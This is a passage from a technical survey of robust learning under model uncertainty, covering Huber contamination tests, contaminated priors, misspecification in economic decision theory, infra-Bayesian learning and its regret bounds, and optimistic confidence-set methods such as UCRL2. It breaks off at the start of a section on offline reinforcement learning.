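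Limiting the likelihood ratios does not by itself help the learner that believed a fair coin was either a 0.4 or a 0.6 coin. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, each head adds 0.28 to its log-odds instead of 0.41. Once it has seen 100 more heads than tails, its odds in favour of the 0.6 coin are still more than a trillion to one. The learner stays undecided only if $\varepsilon$ is at least one sixth. The neighbourhoods of the two coins then both contain the fair coin, so the least favourable distributions are identical and every ratio is 1.

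Huber also noted a drawback of this caution. His test is designed to reduce the influence of the few observations that fit neither hypothesis, but those observations may be the best source of information for improving the model.

### Testing while the data arrive

Huber's sequential test stops when the product of ratios reaches an upper or lower threshold. Quang, in *Robust Sequential Testing*, proved that such a test comes close to minimizing the worst-case expected number of observations as the hypotheses move together and the contamination shrinks at a suitable rate. But Huber did not explain how to set the thresholds for a chosen error rate. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, solve this problem by treating the product as a gambler's money.

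The gambler starts with 1 and bets against the neighbourhood of $P_0$. Each observation multiplies the money by a factor whose average is at most 1 under every distribution in that neighbourhood. Huber's ratio meets this condition because its upper expectation is $(1-\varepsilon)E_{P_0}[\pi]+\varepsilon c''$, and $c''$ is chosen to make this exactly 1. If the true distribution is in the neighbourhood, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A learner can therefore check after every observation and reject the whole neighbourhood if the money reaches 20. The 5% bound holds even if the contamination at each step depends on the earlier data.

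In the example with centres 0 and 1, the logarithm of the money has to reach about 3. With clean data from $P_1$, it grows by an average of 0.5 per observation under the ordinary ratio and 0.32 under Huber's, so the tests need about six and nine observations respectively. If 5% of the data from $P_1$ are contaminated in the most damaging way, the average growth under Huber's ratio falls to 0.26 and the test needs about twelve observations.

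A test designed for the hardest alternative is slow when the truth is easy to distinguish from the neighbourhood. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs*, construct an adaptive test for observations with finitely many possible values. Before each observation, the test estimates the true distribution from the earlier counts and uses the bet that would be best if the estimate were right. The bet limits the ratio of estimated to assumed probabilities as Huber's does, so its average stays at or below 1 even if the estimate is wrong.

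Suppose the learner tests the set-valued hypothesis that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the chance is really 0.8. A gambler who knew the real chance would increase the logarithm of its money by 0.092 per flip on average. The adaptive gambler's expected total after $n$ flips is at most $\ln(n+1)$ lower. To reject the hypothesis with an error rate of one in a million, the logarithm has to reach 13.8. The adaptive gambler's expected value reaches 13.8 within about 210 flips, while a bet designed to distinguish a 0.6 coin from a 0.65 coin takes about 370. Credal sets can therefore be tested and rejected like any other hypothesis, but a method for learning which set is right requires further theory.

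### Contaminating the prior

Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, apply the same formula to a Bayesian's prior. If $\pi_0$ is the prior that someone has stated, they consider all priors

$$\pi=(1-\varepsilon)\pi_0+\varepsilon q,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the amount of error in $\pi_0$ that seems possible and $q$ is the contamination. They then study the range of posterior probabilities across this set.

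Contaminating the prior differs from contaminating the data because the prior enters the calculation only once. If $\pi_0$ gives the 0.4 and 0.6 coins a weight of 0.5 each and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the weight on the 0.6 coin starts between 0.45 and 0.55. After ten more heads than tails, it lies between 0.979 and 0.986. But if the real coin is fair, every prior in the set leads to the same mistake as the original, because none gives any weight to a fair coin. The contamination moves the log-odds by at most 0.2, while the data can move them by 40.

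More data do not always narrow the range of posterior probabilities across the set. Suppose $\pi_0$ spreads its weight evenly over all chances of heads, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and exactly half of the flips are heads. Some priors in the set give the 95% interval of the original posterior a probability of only 67% after 1,000 flips, and only 19% after 100,000. These priors put the contamination just outside the interval, on a value that fits the data almost as well as the best one. Restricting the contaminations to symmetric ones with a single peak, one of the narrower classes that Berger and Berliner consider, excludes this case.

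Berger and Berliner give more attention to choosing the prior in the set that gave the data the highest probability and using it for the rest of the analysis. A learner that does this ends up with a single probability distribution and no longer guards against the worst case.

### Charging for distance from the models

Economists have made a similar distinction in decision theory. According to Hansen and Sargent, Frank Knight had considered how people decide when their models might be wrong, but Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms left this problem out. A person who obeys those axioms acts as if maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution. In *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, Hansen and Miao (2018) reintroduce some of that doubt by treating a wrong prediction model and a wrong prior as separate problems.

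*Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* (2020) starts from a set of "structured" models, which someone has written down for a reason, and surrounds them with unstructured alternatives that are statistically close to them. Relative entropy limits how far away the alternatives can be. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, extend maximin to decision-makers who regard all of their structured models as simplifications. Instead of setting a boundary, they allow every distribution and penalise those that are far from the set. If $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of structured models and $D$ is relative entropy, the value of an action $a$ is

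$$V(a)=\min_p\Big\{E_p[r(a,\cdot)]+\lambda\min_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}D(p\,\|\,q)\Big\}.$$

Nature can choose any $p$, but a distribution far from all the models adds a large penalty to the value, so it rarely attains the minimum. As $\lambda$ grows, the rule approaches maximin over $\mathcal{Q}$. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the rule approaches judging each decision by the worst outcome that any of the models allows.

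Let $\mathcal{Q}$ contain every coin whose chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, and suppose a ticket that pays 1 on heads costs 0.35. Under maximin, the ticket is worth $0.40-0.35=0.05$, so the learner buys it. With $\lambda=10$, the value falls to 0.038 and the learner still buys. With $\lambda=1$, the minimum is at a chance of heads of about 0.20, far outside $\mathcal{Q}$. At that chance the ticket loses 0.153 on average and the penalty adds back 0.094, so the value is $-0.059$ and the learner declines.

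Relative entropy is infinite if $p$ gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under $q$. This criterion therefore offers no protection against events that have probability zero under every structured model, whereas a contamination neighbourhood includes distributions that give them positive probability. For a learner whose models leave out part of the world, wrongly treating such events as impossible may be the more important kind of error.

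In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, Lanzani (2025) makes an agent's caution depend on the evidence. The agent has a prior over its models but fears that the true one is missing. This concern fades if one of the models explains past observations well. In the long run, the agent may maximise ordinary expected utility, use maximin, or behave as in robust control, where the decision-maker guards against distributions close to its model. The outcome depends on how quickly unexplained evidence makes the agent dissatisfied. Its behaviour can also cycle, for example if its models explain the results of cautious actions well but those of bold actions badly, since each kind of action would lead it back to the other.

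### Choosing the limit

One objection to all these methods is that nobody knows $\varepsilon$ or $\lambda$. If a sequential test rejects the neighbourhood with $\varepsilon=0.05$, the learner has evidence that 0.05 is too small. But the learner cannot get evidence from data that a value is too large, because a larger neighbourhood contains every distribution in the smaller one.

The objection is weak when estimating a centre. Suppose a statistician assumes 5% contamination and uses $k=1.40$, but the real share is 20%. The worst-case variance is then 2.18, about 7% higher than the 2.04 achieved by the best $k$. The median and Tukey's median do not use $\varepsilon$, and Chen and colleagues' guarantee for Tukey's median holds for any $\varepsilon$ below one fifth.

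Frank Hampel's approach, which began with his doctoral thesis in the 1960s, also avoids the question. The statistician limits how much influence a single observation may have, then finds the estimator within that limit that has the lowest variance under the assumed model. *Optimally Bounding the GES* shows that this is again Huber's estimator, with a $k$ that depends on the limit. With $k=1.40$, one observation among $n$ can move the estimate by at most about $1.67/n$, and no estimator of this type can lower that maximum below about $1.25/n$. The notes call Huber's version of the problem "just a nice mathematical elaboration" and argue that only Hampel's has a deep statistical meaning.

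$\varepsilon$ has a larger effect in tests and decisions, where it determines whether the two-coin learner ever reaches a conclusion and whether a maximin learner buys a ticket. Saha and Ramdas (2026) treat $\varepsilon$ as part of the question being tested, since it determines which discrepancies from the model the test must not count as evidence against the model. A learner can choose $\varepsilon$ sensibly if it knows how its data go wrong, for instance from the error rate of an instrument.

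This question is much harder to answer if the model is far from the truth. For the coin whose flips come in runs of doubling length, the earlier flips determine the next one, so the chance of heads is always 0 or 1. A total variation neighbourhood of a fair coin needs a radius of 0.5 to include this source, and at that radius it includes every other source of coin flips. A maximin learner with that neighbourhood would refuse to pay anything for a single ticket.

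## Infra-Bayesian learning, where each hypothesis is a set

A contamination neighbourhood puts one set around one model, and someone has to choose its size before seeing any data. An infra-Bayesian learner starts with many sets and uses data to find out which of them contain the true environment. Diffractor (Appel's pseudonym) and Vanessa introduced the approach in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). They want a learner to behave well when its environment has some easily computed properties, even if the environment as a whole is far too complex to compute.

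### A prior over sets

Kosoy's usual example is an endless sequence of bits in which every even bit is 0. The matching hypothesis is the set of all distributions that give these zeros probability 1. The odd bits can be anything, even uncomputable. Her interviewer on AXRP asked why the learner shouldn't average the set into a single distribution. Kosoy answered that any average makes definite predictions about the unconstrained bits, which the learner knows might be wrong.

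The learner has a prior over hypotheses, as a Bayesian does, but judges a policy under each one by its worst case. If $\zeta_i$ is the weight of hypothesis $H_i$ and $U$ is the total reward, it chooses the policy $\pi$ that attains

$$\max_\pi\ \sum_i \zeta_i\ \min_{\mu\in H_i}E_{\mu,\pi}[U].$$

Nature, which Kosoy and Appel often call Murphy, knows the learner's whole policy. A good policy has to allow for the possibility that Nature will give the learner good outcomes for a while to mislead it.

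Suppose a ticket that pays 1 if a coin lands heads costs 0.50, and the learner gives equal weight to two hypotheses: the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, or it is between 0.7 and 0.9. The ticket's worst-case expected gain is $-0.10$ under the first and $0.20$ under the second, which averages to 0.05, so the learner buys. Kosoy points out that the prior and the sets can be merged into a single credal set by taking one member from each set, averaging them with the prior weights, and collecting all the possible results. In this example, the chance of heads in the merged set runs from 0.55 to 0.75, so the ticket's worst-case expected gain is again 0.05.

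The formula makes learning worthwhile, though it doesn't explicitly require the learner to explore or learn. Over a long series of tosses, a learner that watches first and buys only if more than 65% of the tosses are heads does almost as well under each hypothesis as someone who knew which was true. More generally, suppose some policy has a maximin regret of at most 0.001 per round on every hypothesis. The policy that maximises the formula then has a prior-weighted average regret of at most 0.001 per round, so its regret on a hypothesis with a prior weight of 0.01 can't exceed 0.1 per round. As the horizon grows and the 0.001 bound shrinks to zero, so does the 0.1 bound.

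These guarantees still require a form of the grain-of-truth condition, because the true environment must lie in at least one of the sets. A learner can always meet this condition by including the set of all environments, but that hypothesis guarantees only what the learner could get in the most hostile environment. Useful hypotheses are sets small enough to give a stronger guarantee but large enough to contain the true environment.

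### What a partly true hypothesis rules out

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows how a learner can do well on every sharp hypothesis in its class and still fail badly outside it. Suppose every hypothesis is a coin with a fixed bias, and one action's loss is always 1 higher than another's. Consider a policy that takes the worse action only until the flips first fail to alternate. Under any hypothesis, the flips usually stop alternating soon, so the policy takes the worse action fewer than 2.2 times on average. But if the flips always alternate, it takes the worse action forever.

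A larger class of sharp hypotheses removes this failure, but similar failures remain possible. The same essay gives the example of a sequence with a 1 at every square-free position (one not divisible by any square above 1) and a 0 elsewhere. No machine with finitely many states produces this sequence, so a learner whose hypotheses are all such machines can follow a policy that fails on it.

A set-valued hypothesis can prevent the failure without describing the sequence. Suppose each 1 adds 5 to the learner's loss, and the hypothesis fixes a 0 at every position divisible by 4 or 9 and leaves the rest open. Nature could put a 1 at each of the two thirds of positions left open, for an average loss of 3.33 per round. But if the learner takes the action with a loss of 1 whenever it sees the square-free pattern, nature can increase the learner's loss by producing that pattern. About 61% of positions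 are square-free, so the average loss is 3.04 from the bits and 1 from the action, or 4.04 in total. The learner's regret is then at least 0.7 per round, so a learner with low regret on this hypothesis can't have this flaw.

This works only if the hypothesis is close to the truth. If the learner's only hypothesis leaves every bit open, nature can make it lose 5 per round by setting every bit to 1, so the learner would lose less by producing the pattern than in the worst case. The flaw then adds nothing to its maximin regret. The essay leaves open whether a class small enough for a real learner could contain a close enough hypothesis for each environment the learner is likely to meet.

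### Omega's bets

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses a betting game to argue for sets. The answers to two yes/no questions are independent, and each is yes with probability one half. Omega, who knows the answers and can predict what the bettor will say, chooses which question to ask. The bettor can answer or decline. A right answer wins 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1.

Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that Omega's choice of question has nothing to do with his answers. He expects to gain $0.5\times1.1-0.5\times1=0.05$, so he bets. But whatever he plans to say, he will be right on both questions only a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters, Omega asks a question that he will get wrong, and his real average is

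$$\tfrac14\times1.1-\tfrac34\times1=-0.475.$$

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, agrees with Bob about the questions but leaves Omega's choice open. Her credal set contains every way the choice could depend on the answers, including the one that makes Bob lose. If she plans to answer both questions, her lower expectation is $-0.475$. If she plans to answer one and decline the other, it is $-0.5$, because in the worst case Omega asks the question she would answer only when she would get it wrong. Declining both gives 0, so she declines both.

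As with the two tickets, a coin flip would change Ingrid's decision, since a random answer that Omega couldn't predict gains 0.05 on average under every member of her set. Diffractor and Vanessa rule this out by giving their learners deterministic policies. To choose randomly, a learner has to use a random number generator in the environment, which might be biased or visible to others. Ingrid's refusal is the best policy only if Omega can also predict the coin flip.

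The essay calls Omega's bets a Dutch book, a series of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. Catonini and Lanzani (2022), who give Dutch-book arguments against misspecified Bayesian learning, use a stricter definition for the deterministic case, in which the agent accepts every bet and ends with a loss in every possible state. Omega's bets don't meet this standard, since Bob wins a quarter of the rounds. Repeated bets come close, because Bob's chance of being ahead after 100 rounds is less than one in a million.

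If Bob gives no weight to the possibility that Omega picks questions against him, no number of losses can change his mind. But if he starts with a weight of just 0.001 on that possibility, his results raise its log-odds by 0.13 per round on average. He stops betting when its weight reaches about 0.095, after about 36 rounds and a loss of about 17.

By then Bob thinks the correct answer to Omega's question has a 1/4 chance of being yes if he is going to say yes, and a 3/4 chance if he is going to say no. The essay describes this as giving up the normal assumption about causality. That seems too strong, since Bob only has to think that Omega chose the question with his answer in mind, not that his answer changes the truth.

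A better argument for Ingrid is that Bob needs a separate hypothesis for each way in which Omega might choose. Suppose Omega asks questions at random for 1,000 rounds and only then starts choosing against him. Bob gains about 50 in those rounds and becomes almost certain that Omega is honest. He then needs more than 1,100 rounds to change his mind and loses about 540. He could add hypotheses in which Omega changes its behaviour once, and others for more complicated schedules, but Ingrid's single hypothesis covers all of these cases.

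Ingrid's advantage also depends on her prior. If she adds the hypothesis that Omega chooses at random and gives it a weight of $w$, betting on a single round is worth $0.05w-0.475(1-w)$ to her. She bets if $w$ is above about 0.905, and Bob would have the same threshold with the same weights. So the set-valued hypothesis protects her at the start only if she gives it a weight of at least about 0.095.

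### Updating without abandoning the plan

Kosoy and Appel reject the standard update, which conditions each member of a credal set separately, because it can make a maximin learner abandon a plan for no good reason. Diffractor and Vanessa explain the problem with a fair coin that the learner sees before saying "heads" or "tails". The learner doesn't know which of two environments it is in, and has no probabilities for them:

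- In COPY, it gets 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 if it doesn't.
- In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 whatever it says when the coin lands tails. When the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

| Plan | Average in COPY | Average in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
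| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Name the other side | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best of these plans is always to say "tails". Now suppose the coin lands heads. Both environments gave heads probability one half, so conditioning leaves the learner as unsure between them as before. Either word earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the learner is now indifferent between the words, although it clearly preferred "tails" when planning. If REVERSE HEADS paid 0.1 instead of 0 for saying "heads" here, the learner would switch to "heads", and its overall plan would guarantee only 0.3 instead of 0.5.

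Conditioning on heads leaves out what the learner expected to gain if the coin had landed tails. This amount was $0.5\times1=0.5$ in COPY and $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ in REVERSE HEADS. Adding these amounts back makes saying "heads" worth 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, and saying "tails" worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the learner says "tails", as planned.

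In the general rule, each member of the set is a pair $(\lambda\mu,b)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution, $\lambda$ is a scale and $b$ is an offset. Write $\mu(f)$ for the expected value of $f$ under $\mu$. The pair gives a reward function $f$ the value $\lambda\mu(f)+b$. Let $L$ be 1 on the histories that fit the new observation and 0 on the rest, and let $g$ be the reward that the learner's plan would have earned on the rest. The update is

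$$(\lambda\mu,\ b)\ \longmapsto\ \big(\lambda\mu L,\ \ b+\lambda\mu((1-L)g)\big).$$

The scale and the distribution now record how likely the member made the observation, and the offset records the value settled on the branches that the observation ruled out. If the learner's reward on the remaining histories is $f$, the updated pair gives it the value

$$\lambda\mu(Lf)+b+\lambda\mu((1-L)g)=\lambda\mu\big(Lf+(1-L)g\big)+b.$$

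The right-hand side is the value that the original pair gave to the whole plan. Every member keeps its value, so the minimum over the set stays the same. A plan that was best before the observation is therefore still best after it. The learner then shifts and rescales all the values to a standard range, which preserves their order.

If the set has only one member, the offset adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it doesn't affect the choice and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. With several members the offsets can differ, and the update then depends on the learner's rewards and on what it would have done if things had gone otherwise. Two learners with the same prior and evidence can therefore end up with different beliefs because they want different things, so an infra-Bayesian, unlike a Bayesian, can't separate what to believe from what to want. The learner could avoid updating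 by choosing its whole policy at the start, but over a long life this would mean planning for every possible history.

Kosoy's illustration is counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in which Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the player for \$100. On tails, it pays \$1 million, but only if it predicts that the player would have paid on heads. A player who has seen heads gains nothing by paying, yet players who would pay gain \$499,950 on average.

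The infra-Bayesian hypothesis leaves Omega's prediction open but makes a false prediction impossible by attaching an empty set to that event. The minimum over an empty set counts as infinity, so the worst case never includes a false prediction. After heads, the member in which Omega predicted payment has an offset of \$500,000, and the member in which it predicted refusal has an offset of 0. If the player pays, only the first member remains possible and the value is $500{,}000-50$, whereas refusing leaves only the second and a value of 0, so the player pays.

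Kosoy acknowledges that the method fails if the environment punishes the learner for what it would do in a situation that has no chance of arising. In one version of Newcomb's problem, for example, a transparent box contains \$1 million only if Omega predicts that the player, on seeing it full, would leave behind a second box containing \$1,000. If Omega leaves the first box empty, the player never sees it full, so the prediction goes untested. Making the player's actions slightly random fixes this, but Kosoy calls the fix "a little hacky".

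### Which classes a learner can learn

A class of hypotheses is learnable if some way of choosing policies makes the maximin regret per round approach zero for every hypothesis in the class as the learner's horizon grows. The simplest learnable classes consist of infra-bandits, hypotheses in which nature's options in each round depend only on the learner's action in that round. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves that every class of infra-bandits with finitely many actions is learnable.

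The learner in the proof usually plays the action with the best average reward so far. It never stops trying the others, but it does so less and less often. Let $V^*$ be the best guarantee under the true hypothesis, and let $a^*$ be the action that provides it. Nature has to draw every outcome of $a^*$ from the set that the true hypothesis allows, so over many trials the average reward of $a^*$ can't stay noticeably below $V^*$. The action the learner favours has an average at least as high, because otherwise the learner would switch to $a^*$. Nature can make a bad action look good for a while only by giving the learner high rewards for it, and the learner stops favouring the action once its average falls too low.

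This learner copes much better than Bob with an Omega that is honest for 1,000 rounds and then turns against it. Betting earns the learner about 50 over the honest rounds. About 105 rounds after Omega turns, the average gain from betting falls below zero, and from then on the learner declines to bet except in its rare trials.

The learner in this proof stores one average per action and no sets. Kosoy notes that algorithms for adversarial bandits, such as Exp3, already handle problems with few actions. Set-valued hypotheses become useful when the learner has too many actions to try, or when its actions change the state of the world.

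In the second case, a learner can make mistakes that it can't undo. As with policy regret, no learner can guarantee low regret if its first action may settle every later reward. Infra-bandits exclude such traps because nature's options are the same in every round. After a mistake, nature may choose the worst option in its set in every later round, but $V^*$ is already defined by that worst case, so the guarantee still holds.

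Kosoy has also proved learnability for a class of hypotheses with finitely many hidden states, provided that from any state the learner has a policy that reaches any other state with certainty, whatever nature does. This condition is much stronger than the one for an ordinary environment, because it must hold even against an opponent trying to keep the learner out of a state. The real world doesn't satisfy it, most obviously because learners can die or break. Classical learning theory has the same difficulty.

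### Linear hypotheses and infinitely many actions

Kosoy's paper on imprecise bandits gives a rate of learning for some problems with infinitely many actions. In one example, a town sets the durations of its traffic lights each day. Some residents drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and another road crosses both routes. The average number of leisure trips per day and the average number of trips on the crossing road are unknown constants. But how the leisure trips divide between the beach and the cinema can change every day for any reason, including the lights' durations.

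The traffic here has no fixed distribution for an ordinary bandit algorithm to learn. Algorithms for adversarial bandits need either few actions or a reward that varies smoothly with the action, but drivers might abruptly switch routes when one light becomes slightly longer. The set-valued hypothesis has only two unknown numbers. For any setting of the lights, in the worst case, all the leisure traffic takes the route with the longer average wait. The learner's regret is its loss relative to the setting that does best against this behaviour.

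Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what nature will do within it:

1. Start with a confidence set that contains every hypothesis in the class.
2. Find the hypothesis in the set that offers the highest guarantee, and choose its best action.
3. Repeat the action until the average outcome is precise enough to narrow the set substantially in some direction.
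4. Remove the hypotheses that don't fit the average, and return to step 2.

As long as outcomes fit the optimistic hypothesis, the learner is earning at least what that hypothesis guarantees, which is at least as much as the true one does. If they don't fit, the learner rules the hypothesis out. Each cycle shrinks the confidence set by at least a constant factor in volume, so only a limited number of cycles can be costly. Over $N$ rounds, the expected regret is at most of order

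$$\frac{R}{S}\,D_Z^{2}\,D_W^{5/6}\sqrt N,$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with $N$. $D_Z$ is the number of dimensions of the hypothesis class, and $D_W$ is the number of linear conditions that a hypothesis imposes. $S$ and $R$ have no counterparts in the classical theory. $S$ is small when nature's set meets the boundary of the possible outcomes at a shallow angle, and $R$ measures how unevenly the conditions respond to changes in the hypothesis. Kosoy's thesis proves that for some classes, no bound that grows as a power of $N$ below 1 can do without them.

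The theorem requires each credal set to consist of all the distributions whose average outcome satisfies certain linear equations. These equations must depend linearly on the unknown parameters, and the learner must know how. For example, a hypothesis can fix the average number of trips, or the probability of one event given another. It can't just restrict the chance of heads to between 0.4 and 0.6, because that is a pair of inequalities. Kosoy reports that simple hypotheses that only limit the average reward often have poor regret bounds.

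The bound is also loose. In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's drugs every month. Two of the three symptoms follow known formulas with unknown parameters, and the third is unpredictable. The paper gives $D_Z=10$, $D_W=5$, $S=1$ and $R\le12$, so the factor in front of $\sqrt N$ is about 4,600, even without the constants and logarithms. If rewards span a range of 2, the bound exceeds the most the doctor could lose until about five million months have passed. The bound shows that regret per round goes to zero, but it isn't useful for a single patient.

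### Robust decision processes

Appel and Kosoy drop the requirement of linear equations and allow each hypothesis to attach any closed convex set to each action. They measure how hard a class of hypotheses is to learn by its decision-estimation coefficient. Suppose the learner has an estimate of how the environment behaves, and some hypotheses are hard to tell apart from that estimate using the actions it takes. The coefficient is roughly the reward per round that the learner may have to give up if one of those hypotheses is true, even if it chooses its actions as well as possible.

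When hypotheses are sets, whether data can tell two of them apart can depend on which one the data came from. Data from a coin whose chance of heads stays between 0.45 and 0.55 can never refute the hypothesis that it lies between 0.4 and 0.6, but data from a coin that ranges over the wider interval can refute the narrower hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy therefore measure only how far the estimate is from being inside the hypothesis, not how far the hypothesis is from being inside the estimate.

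Their algorithm takes its estimates from a procedure modelled on a prediction market and picks the actions that minimise the coefficient. Its regret over $T$ rounds is at most

$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

Here $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ is the largest value of the coefficient when hypotheses within a distance of about $\varepsilon$ count as hard to tell apart. The quantity $\beta$ bounds the total squared error of the estimates, $\alpha$ bounds the total amount by which they overstate the reward, and $\delta$ is the chance that these bounds fail. For a finite class, $\beta$ grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, the regret grows as $\sqrt T$. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, no learner can keep its worst-case regret to order $T^c$ for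 any $c<1$. For the linear bandits, this method reduces the dependence on the dimension of the class from $D_Z^2$ to $D_Z$, as in the classical theory.

The main application is to robust Markov decision processes with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, in which the learner sees the states but not nature's choices. Apart from logarithmic factors, the two available bounds on maximin regret were

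$$H^2S^{1/3}A^{1/3}T^{2/3}\ \text{ (Tian and colleagues)},\qquad H\sqrt{S^3AT}\ \text{ (Appel and Kosoy)}.$$

The class of all robust processes of a given size has infinitely many dimensions, so Appel and Kosoy replace it with a much simpler one. For each step and state, a simplified hypothesis specifies one action and states that, on average, the immediate reward plus some function $f$ of the next state will be at least $c$ if the learner takes that action. It doesn't constrain anything else, including what the other actions do. If $f$ is the reward that the learner can guarantee from the next state onwards and $c$ is the total guarantee, these inequalities together give the same guarantee as the full process. Every process in the original class has a simplified version that is true whenever the original is, and low regret on the simplified version implies low regret on the original. So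 the learner can compete with someone who knows the full set of nature's options while learning only one inequality for each step and state.

The new bound grows with $\sqrt T$ instead of $T^{2/3}$, but it also grows much faster with the number of states. Ignoring constants, logarithms and a factor of $H$ in the older bound that comes from a looser assumption about rewards, the new bound is smaller only when $T$ exceeds about $S^7A$. That threshold is 256 episodes for two states and two actions, but 40 million for ten states and four actions.

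Appel and Kosoy assume that nature has at least one permitted way of behaving under which the learner's expected reward over the rest of an episode never exceeds 1. Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they left open whether an efficient one can also reach $\sqrt T$. The result also relies on episodes to exclude irreversible mistakes, since each episode starts from the same initial state, under the same limits on nature, however badly the last one went. This suits a robot practising in a laboratory, where someone can put it back at the start. It is less suited to managing an investment portfolio, which Appel and Kosoy also suggest as a use for their framework, because an investor who loses everything can't start again.

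## Confidence sets in exploration and offline reinforcement learning

Infra-Bayesian learners use sets of models for the parts of the world that more data can't settle, whereas most reinforcement learning theory uses them for uncertainty that more data could reduce. This theory assumes that the environment is a single Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state and action determine the reward and the next state with fixed but unknown probabilities. The learner keeps a confidence set of the models that are plausible given its data. It plans for the best model in the set if it can collect more data, but many theorists advise it to plan for the worst if it can't.

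### One set and two opposite rules

Suppose a learner chooses between two actions, which the bandit literature calls arms. It has pulled arm A 1,000 times and succeeded 60% of the time, and it has pulled arm B four times and succeeded three times. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of $n$ results between 0 and 1 is likely to be from the true mean. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the distance is at most

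$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With $\delta=0.05$, this is 0.043 for A and 0.68 for B.

| | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Lower bound | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Upper bound | 0.64 | 1 |
| Posterior mean under a uniform prior | 0.60 | 0.67 |

An optimist compares the upper bounds and tries B, while a pessimist compares the lower bounds and keeps A. A Bayesian with a uniform prior and one pull left compares the posterior means and picks B.

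Optimism suits a learner that can keep pulling, because its mistakes produce the data that correct them. If B's true mean is 0.5, about 90 pulls of B bring its upper bound below A's, and the learner gets about 9 fewer successes than pulling A would have given. If B's true mean is 0.75, the learner gains an average of 0.15 successes on every pull from then on. A pessimist would pull A forever, and with no new data, B's lower bound would stay at 0.07.

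The balance changes if the learner must choose one arm now for the next 10,000 pulls. An optimist that chooses B loses 1,000 successes if B's mean is 0.5, because it cannot switch after seeing poor results.

### Optimism in a Markov decision process

In an MDP, the learner is also unsure where its actions lead. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, extend optimism to this case with an algorithm called UCRL2. At the start it knows only the number of states $S$, the number of actions $A$ and its permitted chance of failure $\delta$. It then repeats four steps:

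1. For each state and action, count the visits $N$ so far, and compute the average reward and the frequency of each next state.
2. Form the set of all MDPs close to these estimates. At time $t$, a model's mean reward may differ from the average by at most $\sqrt{7\ln(2SAt/\delta)/2N}$. Its transition probabilities may differ from the frequencies by at most $\sqrt{14S\ln(2At/\delta)/N}$ in total.
3. Find a model in the set and a policy whose long-run average reward is within $1/\sqrt t$ of the highest that any model in the set allows.
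4. Follow that policy until the visits to some state and action since step 1 equal all the earlier visits to that pair, then start again.

The algorithm can do step 3 without searching the models one by one. It assigns every action its highest allowed reward, then moves as much probability as the limit permits from the worst next states to the best one. If the probabilities may differ from their estimates by 0.2 in total and the estimated chance of reaching the best state is 0.3, the optimistic model raises that chance to 0.4, because the 0.1 taken from other states also counts toward the total. In a robust MDP, nature instead moves probability from the best next states to the worst.

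As in the proof for Kosoy's IUCB, when the truth is in the set, the regret is at most the amount by which the optimistic model overstates what the policy earns, apart from the small error in step 3. This amount shrinks as visits accumulate. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the total regret after $T$ steps is at most

$$34\,DS\sqrt{AT\ln(T/\delta)}.$$

The diameter $D$ is the average number of steps the fastest policy takes to travel between the two states that are furthest apart. The bound is useful only if $D$ is finite, which rules out traps from which the learner can't return. Jaksch and colleagues also prove that, for large enough problems, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$ on some MDP.

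With 10 states, 4 actions, a diameter of 10 and $\delta=0.05$, the upper bound becomes informative, falling below the largest possible regret, only after about 1.1 billion steps. *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (2019) reduces the upper bound to the order of $\sqrt{DSAT}$, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. But its theorem requires more than $10^{60}$ steps for the same problem.

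UCRL2 can also handle an MDP that changes a known number of times if it discards its data and restarts at scheduled times. If the MDP takes $\ell$ different forms, the regret grows as $\ell^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt T$.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning uses records that someone else has collected, such as records of patients' treatments or human driving, when experiments are expensive or dangerous. The learner has to choose a policy without testing it.

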